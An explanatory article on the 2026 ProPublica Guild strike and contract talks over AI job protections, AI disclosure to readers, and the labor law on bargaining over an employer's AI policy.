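# The ProPublica strike of April 2026 and the dispute over AI job protections

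## What is ProPublica, and what were its staff negotiating?

On 8 April 2026, about 150 employees of ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom in the United States, went on strike for 24 hours. Their union, the ProPublica Guild, had been negotiating a first contract with management for more than two years, and one of its demands was a limit on replacing jobs with artificial intelligence. Members ratified a four-year contract in late July 2026. It requires ProPublica to keep an AI policy, but the union's summary of the deal mentions no ban on layoffs caused by AI.

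### The newsroom

ProPublica is based in New York and has published since 2008. It relies on donations and specializes in slow, expensive investigations, such as its 2023 reporting on the gifts that Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas received from the billionaire Harlan Crow. It had won eight Pulitzer Prizes by the time of the strike. ProPublica's *Pulitzer Prize Winners and Finalists* also lists a 2026 award for local reporting, shared with The Connecticut Mirror, which came a month after the strike.

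ProPublica had fewer money worries than most American news organizations. When its staff announced their union in June 2023, at a time when corporate newsrooms were cutting jobs, Sommer and Gurley reported in *ProPublica, lauded journalism nonprofit, is latest newsroom to unionize* that its latest available tax forms showed more than $57 million in assets. In April 2026, ProPublica's spokesperson, Alexis Stephens, said the organization had never had layoffs in its 18 years, Scott reported for The Washington Post in *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI*.

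The union did not dispute that record. Mark Olalde, an environment reporter on its bargaining committee, told the journalism institute Poynter (2026) that he was "not naive enough to believe that layoffs won't happen", least of all while the industry was turning to AI. He wanted the rules in place before any happened. A clean record is some evidence of how managers will behave, but it doesn't bind their successors. The union had expressed worry about future managers in its public statements from the beginning.

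### How the union formed

The staff went public with their union on 21 June 2023. They joined the NewsGuild of New York, a local of the NewsGuild, the main US union of journalists, which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Their unit is "wall-to-wall", meaning it covers the business and operations departments as well as the newsroom. *ON STRIKE*, the NewsGuild's press release of April 2026, lists communications staff, developers, copy editors and reporting fellows among the members.

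Few of the people who spoke for the union in 2023 complained much about ProPublica. One reporter described herself as "a very happy ProPublica employee" in The NewsGuild's launch announcement, *ProPublica workers form a union and join the Guild*. Paul Kiel, who had joined before the site went live, noted in the same announcement that the staff had grown from a few dozen people in one newsroom to more than 180 across the country, and he called a union a natural step in that growth. He told the Post that staff worked "insane hours October through December" to finish big projects before the year ended, when many newsrooms are racing to qualify for prizes. He thought a contract could set clear expectations. Others wanted to keep what they liked about ProPublica as it grew.

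Nonprofit newsrooms were slow to unionize, partly because of a belief that decent employers didn't need unions. Richard Tofel, ProPublica's former president, argued in 2023 that unions are "less necessary" where management genuinely cares for the workforce. The Objective (2023), a publication about power and inequity in journalism, rejected that argument. It reported that seven of the ten largest members of the Institute for Nonprofit News had unions, counting ProPublica's recognized union and one on the way at CalMatters, a California nonprofit.

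A US employer can insist that a new union prove its support in a secret ballot run by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law. It can also grant voluntary recognition, which means accepting other proof, usually signed cards, without a ballot. At the Center for Public Integrity, another investigative nonprofit, the union collected cards from a majority of eligible staff and sent management a letter asking for recognition. Management agreed eight days later, and a neutral arbitrator then confirmed the majority.

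ProPublica also recognized its union voluntarily. The union had about 90% support when it announced its formation. That same day, the president, Robin Sparkman, and the editor in chief, Stephen Engelberg, wrote to staff that they planned to recognize it once they had worked out the details. Sparkman had told employees two years earlier that they were welcome to organize. By the time ProPublica recognized the union, 97% of eligible staff supported it and the unit had more than 130 members, according to The NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins voluntary recognition*.

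The union has given two incompatible dates for that recognition. Its April 2026 release gives August 2023. Three months later, The NewsGuild announced in *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* that members had ratified the contract on a Friday, "three years to the day" after official recognition, which implies late July 2023. August is almost certainly right. The union's 2023 notice puts the recognition on a Thursday, and Cultural Workers Organize's *Digital media unionizing timeline*, a research project's log of newsroom unions, dates it to 3 August 2023, a Thursday. Any late July date that fell on a Friday in 2026 fell on a Monday in 2023. The anniversary may count from an earlier step in the process, or the union may have rounded by a few days for the headline.

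### Why the first contract took so long

Recognition gives a union little beyond the right to bargain. The two sides then negotiate a contract, which lets each hold the other to what they agree on pay, discipline, layoffs and hours. The contract takes effect only when the union's members ratify it, according to a guide from Museums Moving Forward, a group concerned with museum workplaces. It usually lasts one to five years. Later contracts tend to take less time because there is less new material to negotiate.

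Talks at ProPublica began in December 2023, when relations were already slightly strained. In October, according to the NewsGuild of New York, the new union had demanded that management halt its collaboration with the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette on an investigation of a respirator recall until a strike at that paper ended. On 19 December the NewsGuild filed an unfair labor practice charge (a formal allegation that an employer or union has broken federal labor law) over workplace rules it considered coercive. The NLRB's *ProPublica, Inc* (2023) docket shows that officials approved the charge's withdrawal in August 2026, soon after the contract was done, so the board never had to rule on it.

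By the day of the strike, 979 days had passed since 3 August 2023. New unions take an average of 463 days to ratify a first contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026), so ProPublica's staff had waited more than twice as long and still had four months to go. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes a nearly identical Bloomberg figure of 461 days, based on 553 first contracts from 2005 to 2025. The comparison is rough because a sample of finished contracts leaves out every union that never got one, and so understates the typical wait. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, cites a study in which 43% of new unions still had no contract after two years.

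Explanations for these delays tend to depend on whom the writer works for. Barnes & Thornburg, writing for employers, stresses the amount of work, since the parties must settle wages, benefits, vacations, overtime and work rules without an earlier contract to start from. The Economic Policy Institute stresses employer resistance, citing a study that associates illegal conduct by employers with significant delay. The National Labor Relations Act sets no timeline for reaching a first contract, as Fisher Phillips, another firm that advises employers, notes. A bill to change that, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, had passed the House of Representatives by June 2026 and was before the Senate.

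Newsrooms vary widely in how long they take to reach a first union contract. CalMatters recognized its union 11 days after ProPublica did, and its staff ratified a contract with AI safeguards in March 2025. Management laid off seven of them shortly afterwards. Education Week's staff voted for a union in November 2023 and had a contract in February 2026. At Forbes, where management had refused voluntary recognition, employees voted 67 to 7 for a union in July 2021 and ratified a contract on 1 September 2026. The NewsGuild's *Forbes Union wins first contract four years after unionizing* (2026) puts the gap at four years, but those dates are five years apart. ProPublica was therefore slow but not exceptional. Its delay is hard to attribute only to the work of negotiating a first contract, since CalMatters, also a nonprofit, started at about the same time and finished 16 months sooner.

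### What was on the table

Pay was one of the main subjects. The union wanted raises that kept up with the cost of living, and it wanted to narrow two pay gaps. Local reporters tended to earn less than national ones, and business-side staff, who often had to live in New York City, earned less than journalists. Management answered that its salaries and benefits already exceeded those of many other news organizations. Even Olalde granted that the company was not fighting the union on wages and benefits the way for-profit chains do. The harder arguments were about job security, and they depend on a few terms of American labor relations.

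**Just cause** is a rule that an employer needs a sufficient, provable reason to discipline or dismiss someone. It matters in the United States because employment there is at will by default, meaning a private employer can dismiss a worker for any reason that isn't illegal, or for no reason. By April 2026, ProPublica's management and staff agreed on some form of just cause. The spokesperson told Poynter that the company's proposal mirrored the contracts at The Atlantic and The New Yorker, so the remaining disagreement was presumably over the wording.

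A **seniority rule** gives longer-serving staff more protection in layoffs. Without one, managers choose whom to keep. Unions like the rule because it is hard to manipulate. But an employer may lose a recent hire with a skill it needs, which would be a problem for a newsroom that was bringing in new technical staff. ProPublica's management had not accepted such provisions when the strike began.

**A recall list** gives laid-off employees priority for new openings for a set time. It also makes it harder for an employer to lay someone off and then fill the job with a cheaper hire. Under the July 2026 contract, people stay on the list for 14 months.

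**Grievance and arbitration** is the process a union uses to enforce the other clauses. If the union believes the employer has broken the contract, it files a grievance. If the two sides can't resolve it, a neutral arbitrator hears the case and gives a binding ruling. In December 2025, the union for Politico's journalists won an arbitration ruling that the company had violated its contract by launching two AI products without notifying and consulting the union.

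Until it had a contract, the ProPublica Guild had no such arbitrator to turn to. A worker could take a complaint to the NLRB, which decides whether an employer broke labor law but has no general power to decide whether a dismissal was fair. The NLRB's *Pro Publica, Inc* (2025) docket records a charge that an individual filed on 5 September 2025 over discipline and unilateral changes, which are changes to working conditions that an employer makes without first bargaining with the union. A second NLRB docket of the same name (2025) records a charge that another individual filed on 13 November, which adds alleged threats or promises by the employer and an alleged denial of the right to have a union representative present at a disciplinary interview. The dockets give no facts behind these allegations.

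### How ProPublica was already using AI

When the union made its AI demands, ProPublica had already used AI for several years, mostly to read material that no reporter had time to read. Charles Ornstein, a ProPublica editor, described three such projects in a March 2025 ProPublica article.

In 2023, ProPublica reporters working with The Salt Lake Tribune wanted to find cases of sexual misconduct in a large collection of disciplinary reports on mental health professionals in Utah. They gave an AI model keywords and examples of confirmed cases and asked it to pick out similar ones. Two reporters then checked each result against licensing records. For an investigation of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, reporters had hundreds of hours of unlabeled audio and video, some of it very graphic. ProPublica ran open-source AI software on its own systems to transcribe and classify the recordings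 so that reporters could match related files and reconstruct the day.

The best-known example came in February 2025, after Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a database of about 3,500 National Science Foundation grants that he considered "woke" or neo-Marxist. His aides had built it by searching project descriptions for 699 key terms. ProPublica gave the same descriptions to one of the models behind ChatGPT and told it to read them as an investigative journalist would and identify what might have put each grant on the list. The prompt, partly reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), told the model to leave the answer blank if the reason was unclear. The blanks interested the reporters most because they pointed to grants with no visible political content. They then read the researchers' full summaries of those grants and many others. One was a $470,000 study of the evolution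 of mint plants, which seems to have made the list because its application contained the words "diversify" and "female".

Agnel Philip, who wrote that story with Lisa Song, told Ornstein that the technology held "a ton of promise" for finding leads but needed a lot of human supervision. By July 2026 Philip, one of the newsroom's more accomplished users of AI, was chair of the ProPublica Guild, so the dispute was not simply between AI enthusiasts and people who refused to use it.

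None of these projects took over work that staff had already been doing. Ornstein also wrote that ProPublica's journalists wrote its stories, newsletters and headlines themselves. A project that began in 2025 came closer to ordinary staff work. ProPublica was one of ten news organizations chosen for two-year fellowships in a Lenfest Institute for Journalism program supported by Microsoft and OpenAI. It hired two engineers, Dana Chiueh and Aaron Brezel, with money from Lenfest and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Objective's *Workers at nation’s largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike* describes their project as exploring an AI system to help the engagement team sort readers' tips and route them to the right people. Sorting tips is a regular part of an engagement team's work. There is no sign that anyone lost a job because of the project, but a union would understandably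 want a say in the next one.

AI was hardly an issue at ProPublica when the union began, and the launch announcement of June 2023 does not mention it. Elsewhere it was already a concern. That same month, the staff of CNET, a technology site, voted to unionize after the outlet drew criticism for publishing AI-generated articles. The Objective attributes AI's later importance at ProPublica partly to the newsroom's new connection with OpenAI through the Lenfest program. In 2025 the ProPublica Guild also joined 16 other nonprofit newsroom unions in a campaign for common contract language on generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. A contract signed at the average pace, in late 2024, would have come before both the fellowships and the campaign, and might have included very little about AI.

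## What did the union ask for on AI, and what did management offer?

Members of the ProPublica Guild already used AI, and the union did not ask management to keep it out of the newsroom. In a letter to ProPublica's managers, NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss cited the members' work as an example of ethical use. He wrote that reporters investigating cuts at federal health agencies had used AI to help sort job types into groups and had then checked them all by hand (letter quoted in Tucker, 2026, *Support ProPublica Guild, ready to strike for AI safeguards*).

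Some staff hoped AI would take over tedious tasks, while others worried about it replacing work that people do better, according to Sato (2026) in *Unionized ProPublica staff are on strike over AI, layoffs, and wages*. Above all, the staff wanted protection from AI layoffs and a say in how ProPublica used the technology. Agnel Philip, the unit's chair, granted that management had been conservative with AI so far, but said in CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), "we want a seat at that table".

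### The union's demands

In 2025 the Guild and 16 other nonprofit newsroom unions agreed on a shared platform, which borrowed from contracts at CalMatters and at Grist, a climate news site. Under its five points, as reported by The Objective, employers would keep bargaining over generative AI as they introduced it, and would not lay anyone off because of it. They would not surveil how staff used AI tools, and would have a policy on editorial integrity and disclosure. They would also need the union's consent, and have to pay compensation, before making any deal to train AI on published work.

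The Objective connects this platform with the phrase "news not slop" ("slop" means low-quality AI-generated content). "News, Not Slop" is also the name of a larger campaign that the whole NewsGuild launched on 1 December 2025 with its own list of demands, according to its *STANDING UP TO PROTECT JOURNALISM FROM AI SLOP* (2025). Mark Olalde of the ProPublica bargaining committee spoke in support of that campaign.

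Guild members publicly described proposals to ProPublica on three of the platform's five points: layoffs, bargaining and disclosure. It is unclear whether they also made proposals on the other two, surveillance and AI training. They also described a proposal that is not in the platform, a right to refuse an AI tool.

The Guild wanted contract language "that would prohibit layoffs resulting from AI adoption", according to a Nieman Lab article quoted in Slashdot's *First US Newsroom Strike For AI Protections Staged by ProPublica's Journalists*. Under such a clause, ProPublica could adopt any software but could not lay off covered employees because of it. If the union claimed that a layoff broke this rule, an arbitrator would have to decide whether AI was the reason.

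**Continued bargaining.** The union offered to bargain over AI issues as they arose. Managers who wanted to introduce a new tool would have to negotiate with the union about the tool's effects on staff, even in the middle of a contract. Olalde told the magazine Nieman Reports that management had ruled this out (Muldowney, 2026, *The Journalists Striking Over AI*). The proposal would have given the union less power than a veto. The union at EdSource, a nonprofit that covers education in California, did seek a veto, through a rule requiring both it and management to approve generative AI tools.

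Olalde wanted members to have the right to refuse a particular AI tool without facing discipline. He told Poynter that the right would apply if they believed in good faith that the tool would introduce errors, slow down their work or break the company's own ethical guidelines. An employee acting in good faith could be wrong about the tool and still refuse it. The condition about slower work is broad because almost any new software slows people down at first, and a manager might reasonably worry that staff could use it to avoid learning anything new. Olalde said management rejected this language too.

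The union wanted ProPublica to tell the public when it used AI to produce stories. In the AI principles it published in March, ProPublica had already promised disclosure and review by journalists. Scott reported that Olalde said the union agreed with those principles but wanted them in the contract. An employer can change its own policy at any time, but a contract clause stays in force until the contract ends or both sides agree to change it, and an arbitrator can enforce it.

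**No surveillance of AI use.** This point of the shared platform would stop managers from tracking how employees use AI tools. Without it, an employer could reward or penalize people for how often they use the tools. At The New York Times, where the union was also bargaining over AI, managers offered terms on the use of AI in performance reviews. A strict ban on monitoring could make it harder to disclose AI use to readers, though, because editors would have to rely on staff to report it.

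**Consent and pay for AI training.** The platform would give each union a veto over deals that let AI companies train on its members' published work, and a right to payment. By April 2025, OpenAI had signed content-sharing agreements with more than 20 publishers, covering 160 outlets. The New York Times union asked for a share of licensing revenue. A payment clause would have to specify who gets paid, which is not obvious for an archive that many former employees helped to write.

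Olalde said that by the day of the strike the union had made "concession after concession" on AI and had still not won any say over how, why and when ProPublica adopted it. Poynter's article doesn't list the concessions. The good-faith condition on refusing a tool may have been one, because it makes the right to refuse much narrower, but this is a guess.

### What management offered

Management's main counterproposal on jobs was to offer expanded severance packages in the "unlikely event" of AI-related layoffs, said Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer. Bauder (2026), in *More complex by the day*, reported the offer for the Associated Press about a month before the strike but gave no figure.

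The severance management offered would still let ProPublica replace an employee with software whenever it thought the savings were worth the payout, which a ban on AI layoffs would prevent. Both approaches had precedents. According to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, a contract at Politico requires higher severance for AI-related layoffs, and the News Media Guild has an agreement that AI cannot displace its members, who include Associated Press staff.

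Evans told CJR after the strike that ProPublica had also promised the union not to use AI to create digital replicas of employees' work. "Digital replica" usually means an imitation of a person, such as a synthetic version of a reporter's voice reading a story aloud, and a comparable proposal at The New York Times covered reporters' images, voices and likenesses. ProPublica probably conceded little with this promise, because its AI principles already ruled out using AI to generate or manipulate photos, video and audio.

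Managers would not commit to anything more. Evans told the Associated Press that ProPublica should not "freeze editorial decisions" by writing them into a multiyear contract. He told CJR that ProPublica didn't see the contract as "a useful vehicle to make any explicit guarantees". Alexis Stephens, the director of communications, said in a statement to several outlets on the day of the strike that it was "too soon to know exactly how AI will affect our work", and that ProPublica would not promise what it might be unable to deliver. It was looking instead at how AI could leave more room for investigative reporting.

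The union described this position more harshly, saying in December 2025 that management wanted full discretion to replace workers with AI. NewsGuild's *Unionized staff at ProPublica vote to strike* (2026), which announced the strike vote in March, says that management had "rejected any restrictions on replacing jobs with AI". These are an opponent's summaries, and they omit the severance offer, which would have made replacing people more expensive. But the offer would not have stopped management from replacing them, so the description was fair on the point the union cared about most.

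### Can an employer make promises about a technology that changes so fast?

Management had a reasonable case for caution, because AI can change a great deal during the life of a contract. The contract that ProPublica's staff eventually ratified runs for four years. If one of that length had been signed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it would still have been in force on the day of the strike, and nobody writing it would have known what to put in an AI clause. Union officials have the same trouble. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild told the Reuters Institute that bargaining over AI was "like nailing Jell-O to the wall", because the technology changes again as soon as the parties settle something.

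Alex Mahadevan, who studies AI and journalism at Poynter, thought it fair for newsrooms to require human involvement when they use AI, but he pointed out that the wording is open to interpretation. For example, a clause written with articles in mind might forbid a chatbot that answers readers' questions without a human editing the answers, or it might not apply to the chatbot at all. The parties could spend months arguing over which.

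That is a good objection to detailed rules about tools, but a weaker one to a layoff ban, which would restrict dismissals and still let ProPublica change its software whenever it wanted. Evans's remark about freezing editorial decisions also fits a layoff ban poorly, since choosing whom to lay off is not an editorial decision in the usual sense.

Although the ban is about dismissals, the cost of keeping such a promise still depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose that two years into a contract, software could do most of one employee's job. ProPublica would have to retrain that person, find them other work or keep paying for work it no longer needed. This might never happen if AI improved slowly, but it might happen to many people at once if AI improved quickly. A nonprofit that relies on donations has some reason to fear a cost it can't estimate.

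The ban also has a weakness for the union, because someone has to show that AI caused a layoff, and employers rarely cut jobs for a single reason. A manager could cite a drop in donations and have software take over the work later. CalMatters' contract says that AI cannot replace any employee's position, but management announced layoffs within days of ratification, according to NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*. Whatever the reasons for those layoffs, a ban on AI layoffs still lets an employer lay people off for other reasons. It also doesn't cover buyouts or jobs that an employer leaves empty when people quit.

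Management could not easily object that it is hard to tell whether AI caused a layoff, because its own offer of expanded severance for "AI-related layoffs" also required someone to decide which layoffs were AI-related. That offer would also have been a promise about AI in a contract lasting years. So ProPublica was willing to make some binding commitments about the technology, but it resisted those that would take away its discretion.

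A dispute at The Seattle Times later in the year also suggests that newspapers' reluctance to guarantee jobs has at least as much to do with labor costs as with uncertainty about tools. By September 2026 the paper had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026). It had not guaranteed that AI wouldn't replace newsroom jobs, and the union said that copy editors and photographers remained unprotected. If the speed of change were the main obstacle, an employer would probably avoid rules about what AI may do and be more willing to promise job protection. The Seattle Times did the reverse, though it is a different employer and so offers only weak evidence about ProPublica.

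Another answer to management is that the parties can agree to reopen a clause after a year or whenever a new tool appears. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* says that many contracts set up a joint committee of union and management because the technology keeps changing. The ProPublica Guild's proposal to bargain over AI issues as they arose was also a way to keep the contract up to date, so it is hard to see how management could have rejected it as too rigid.

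Management could object that reopening a clause would be slow. The two sides had already spent 28 months on a first contract, and editors who wanted to try a new transcription program would not want to go through more talks first. It's also unclear which rules would apply if the parties reopened the clause and failed to agree. If the old clause stays in force, management is stuck with it, and if it lapses, the union loses its protection just when it needs it. Committees mostly avoid this problem because they have less power. The one that The New York Times' technology staff won after an eight-day strike exists "to discuss the potential impact" of generative AI, and it can't stop a layoff through discussion alone.

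ProPublica had never had layoffs, and Evans called AI layoffs unlikely, so management should have had to give up little by promising not to make them. Some strikers believed management's assurances. Kirsten Berg, a reporter who picketed in Washington, told The Washington Post she had faith that ProPublica wasn't trying to replace reporters with AI, but she wanted management to trust the staff as well.

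By the same reasoning, a ban on something unlikely is also worth little to the people it protects. The union answered that it wanted protection against future managers and a changing industry. But management was saying that it couldn't judge the risk, which made a guarantee harder to give. Management's position was also somewhat inconsistent, since if it was too soon to know how AI would affect ProPublica's work, it was also too soon to call layoffs unlikely. A concession might have had consequences beyond ProPublica as well. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, said that what happened there would set a standard for investigative journalism. That gave the union a reason to push harder, and perhaps management a reason to hold back.

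On balance, management's argument justified keeping the rules about tools short, general and open to revision, but not refusing a layoff ban. The better argument against a ban was that it might become expensive. The two sides could have bargained over that directly, for instance by limiting the ban to the first years of the contract or requiring ProPublica to offer retraining before it cut a job.

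### Do readers want disclosure?

The demand for disclosure rests on the idea that readers have a right to know about AI use and will trust a newsroom more for being open about it. Surveys support the first claim. In March 2025, Poynter/University of Minnesota's *2025 Survey on Americans’ Attitudes about Journalism and AI* asked a nationally representative sample of 1,128 adults how important it was for news organizations to disclose different uses of AI. For writing the text of stories, 52% said it was very important and another 20% said it was somewhat important. For editing photographs, the figures were 56% and 15%.

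Benjamin Toff, who directs the Minnesota Journalism Center at the University of Minnesota, has found that disclosure tends to lower trust. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon recruited 1,483 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read one of three articles that a company's AI software had written, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented outlet. The researchers randomly varied whether readers saw a label saying the outlet had used AI to generate the article, and whether they saw a list of its sources. Readers then rated the outlet's trustworthiness from 0 to 10.

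Readers' trust in the outlet averaged 5.9 without the AI label and 5.5 with it. The gap is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but statistically significant. Readers who saw the label did not rate the article itself as noticeably less accurate or less fair. Despite their lower trust in the outlet, 84% of them said news organizations should alert people to AI use, as did 81% of those who saw no label.

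The drop in trust mostly disappeared when the article came with its list of sources. It was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about how journalists work, which may well describe many of ProPublica's readers. Earlier research on headlines may explain the drop. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), those researchers thought people took an "AI-generated" label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

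Toff and Simon tested articles written entirely by AI for a fictional outlet, whereas ProPublica is well known and did not use AI to write its stories. Toff's later project with Trusting News, a group that helps newsrooms earn readers' confidence, tested uses of AI closer to ProPublica's. In an experiment with 3,995 people, labels disclosing that journalists had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyze documents also reduced trust by a small but statistically significant amount, according to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. ProPublica had used AI for both tasks, but the outlet in this experiment was also fictional. In an experiment with 2,008 people, labels on translations and story summaries from two real outlets, Swissinfo and USA Today, did not significantly reduce trust.

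The project also surveyed readers who came across real AI labels at ten newsrooms. Of those who answered, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. In the same survey, 30% thought newsrooms should never use AI, a figure that appeared in the Associated Press's coverage of the ProPublica dispute. That figure is probably too high for the general public, because the readers chose whether to take part and 80% of them had at least a bachelor's degree. In the representative survey of March 2025, 20% thought newsrooms should never use AI.

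These findings give the union a better argument for a contract clause than the claim that openness builds trust. If each honest label slightly reduces trust in an outlet, its managers will always be tempted to label less, which a voluntary policy would allow and a binding clause would forbid. The clause would need careful wording. Mahadevan argued that AI now has so many uses in reporting that a rule to disclose all of them could be a disservice to readers. A clause might also fail if it ignored how labels are displayed. In the experiment with real outlets, only 44% of people noticed labels they had to move the cursor over to see, compared with more than 80% for labels in a sidebar or at the bottom of the article. The research also suggests ways to limit the loss of trust. Listing sources helped, and readers had more confidence in an outlet when the label explained how and why it had used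 AI and said that a person had checked the result.

### Pay, discipline and seniority

The ProPublica Guild's fundraising page for the strike, *Support ProPublica Workers in Our Fight for a Fair Contract*, listed AI last among the union's issues, after job security, a fair disciplinary process and wages. The wage demands included closing the pay gaps for local reporters and business staff.

Some of the union's other demands would also have given employees some protection against AI. A seniority rule would apply to any layoff, so employees would not have to prove that AI caused it, but the rule would determine who lost their jobs without saving any. Under a just cause rule, an employee whom ProPublica punished for refusing to use an AI tool could ask an arbitrator whether the refusal justified the punishment, even without a separate right to refuse. That right would have made the arbitrator's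 decision more predictable.

Both sides claimed to be asking for nothing unusual. Jeff Ernsthausen, the unit's secretary, called the union's demands "very basic, very standard union protections" in TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*. Management compared its proposals on issues other than AI with The Atlantic and The New Yorker. In TheWrap's version, management also named The New York Times and compared its proposals with what those employers had offered, which is an easier standard to meet. The New York Times' contract with its journalists had expired in February, so the newspaper's latest offers were not terms that any union had accepted.

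Olalde preferred to compare ProPublica with other nonprofits, and said that Grist and CalMatters had agreed to stronger protections. Neither side could cite a settled norm on AI. Schleuss counted 57 NewsGuild contracts that mentioned it, out of 283 in the United States.

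## Could ProPublica publish an AI policy without bargaining over it?

In March 2026, while still negotiating with its union over AI, ProPublica published its own principles for using the technology. The union agreed with the principles but took the matter to the NLRB, arguing that management had to bargain before adopting them. Earlier newspaper cases suggest that ProPublica could set most of these standards on its own. Its position was weaker on vague rules that it could discipline employees for breaking.

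### The five principles

ProPublica wrote the principles for its readers and put them on its website.

The accountability principle makes ProPublica's journalists responsible for everything it publishes. Staff must review any work that involved AI, and it must meet the same editorial standards as other work. Under the verification principle, staff treat AI output as unverified source material, because the tools make errors, invent information and reflect bias. They check facts and claims independently before publication.

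ProPublica promises to tell readers when AI has played "a meaningful role" in reporting a story. It doesn't define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether a reporter who used AI only to transcribe an interview would have to mention it. ProPublica also promises to handle confidential information only in secure, trusted systems and to take care not to put confidential source documents into public AI tools.

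In its principle on integrity, ProPublica rules out using AI to make or alter pictures, sound or video "in ways that could mislead our audience", and says that AI tools do not replace its journalists' original reporting, analysis and judgment.

Some press reports dropped the words about misleading the audience. TheWrap, for example, reported that ProPublica would not use AI to generate or manipulate photos, videos and audio, which sounds like a complete ban. The actual wording doesn't rule out a clearly labeled AI illustration, or a labeled synthetic voice that reads a story aloud. So management's separate promise to the union about digital replicas may have gone further than the principles after all. The principles don't forbid AI-written articles either, as long as staff review them and journalists supply the reporting and judgment. Mark Olalde of the union's bargaining committee called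 the guidelines "a little bit squishy" in an interview with Sato. He said there was general agreement that ProPublica wasn't using AI to write or to create photos and videos "at this point".

The principles don't address layoffs, discipline or how staff could influence the choice of tools. Olalde told Poynter that this was "a glaring hole". The promise that AI will not replace journalists' reporting comes closest to protecting jobs, but ProPublica could keep that promise with half as many journalists. The promise also doesn't cover the union's members on the business side. ProPublica said it would update the principles as the technology changed.

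ProPublica's *Code of Ethics* contains a shorter, stricter version of the same five principles, with several written as things staff "must" do. Employees have to read the code when they join, once a year and whenever ProPublica updates it, and then confirm in writing that they have read it. Violations can lead to discipline "up to and including dismissal". It is unclear when ProPublica added the lines on AI. Olalde told Sato in April that the company had not formally written down anything beyond the text on its website, so the lines may have come later. The date matters because labor law treats a rule with penalties differently from a statement of ideals.

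### What the union alleged

The NewsGuild of New York filed its charge on 6 April 2026, two days before the strike. The NLRB's *Pro Publica* (2026) docket, case 02-CA-384424, lists a single allegation, a unilateral change in breach of section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act. According to The Objective, the union dated the "unilateral implementation of AI policy" from 13 March. Individuals also alleged unilateral changes in two charges they filed in the autumn of 2025, but that was months before the policy.

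Management told Poynter that it had sent the principles to the union's bargaining committee before publishing them and that "they offered no meaningful edits". Olalde replied that the union had no chance to change the policy or bargain over it. Alexis Stephens, ProPublica's spokesperson, told Scott that the union's complaints about the policy were "unfounded".

Both accounts could be true. Management gave the union notice by sending the text, but bargaining also requires a willingness to negotiate over its contents. A lot depends on how much time the union had, whether it asked to bargain and what management replied. If the union had reasonable notice and never asked, ProPublica could argue that the union had waived its right to bargain, though the union could answer that asking would have been pointless if management presented the text as final.

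### The duty to bargain

Section 8(a)(5) makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to refuse to bargain with its employees' union. Section 8(d) defines bargaining as meeting at reasonable times and conferring in good faith about wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. An employer has to negotiate over these subjects but doesn't have to agree. ProPublica could lawfully have turned down a ban on AI layoffs at every meeting for two years if it was bargaining in good faith.

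An employer generally cannot change a mandatory subject of bargaining on its own while talks continue. This rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz et al* (1962). The case involved a steel fabricator negotiating with a new union of its technical employees. Without consulting the union, the company cut paid sick leave from ten days a year to five but let employees carry over more unused days. It also introduced automatic raises more generous than those it had just offered the union and gave merit raises to 20 of about 50 employees.

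The company argued that it had broken no law unless the NLRB found that it was bargaining in bad faith overall. The Court disagreed, holding that changing a condition under negotiation frustrates the purpose of bargaining much as a flat refusal to talk would. The sick leave change, for example, would hurt some employees and help others, so the company might have given up something it could have traded, or divided the union's members and made it harder for their negotiators to take a position.

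Under *Katz*, it would not be enough for ProPublica to show that it meant well or that the union liked the principles. An employer can break the rule with a change that employees welcome. The union wanted these same principles in the contract, so management could have offered them in exchange for a concession.

The rule has an exception for an impasse, the point at which good-faith talks have no real prospect of reaching agreement. The employer may then impose terms it has already offered. ProPublica would have had difficulty arguing that talks were at an impasse in April, since the two sides were still negotiating and reached a contract three months later.

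ProPublica might instead have argued that it had always written its own editorial standards and was only continuing to do so. In *Wendt Corporation*, the NLRB (2023) narrowed this "past practice" defense, overturning a 2017 decision that had given employers more freedom. It ruled that an employer negotiating a first contract cannot use past practice to justify changes that involve its own discretion. Writing principles for a new technology involves a great deal of discretion, so *Wendt* helps the union.

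### Decisions at the core of a business

*Katz* applies only if the change concerns a mandatory subject of bargaining. In *Fibreboard Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a company should have bargained before giving union members' maintenance work to an outside contractor. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but argued in a separate opinion that employers need not bargain over decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control," even when those decisions eliminate jobs. One of his examples was investment in labor-saving machinery, a description that fits much AI software.

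The Supreme Court took up the question again in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over its decision to end the contract. It said the law should require bargaining over such decisions only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. But the company did have to bargain over the effects on employees, early enough for the talks to be meaningful.

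These cases suggest that ProPublica's managers could often buy an AI tool without bargaining over it, but would have to bargain if the tool led to job losses or significantly changed people's duties. The union therefore already had a legal right to part of what it wanted when it offered to negotiate over AI issues as they arose, at least until a contract waived that right.

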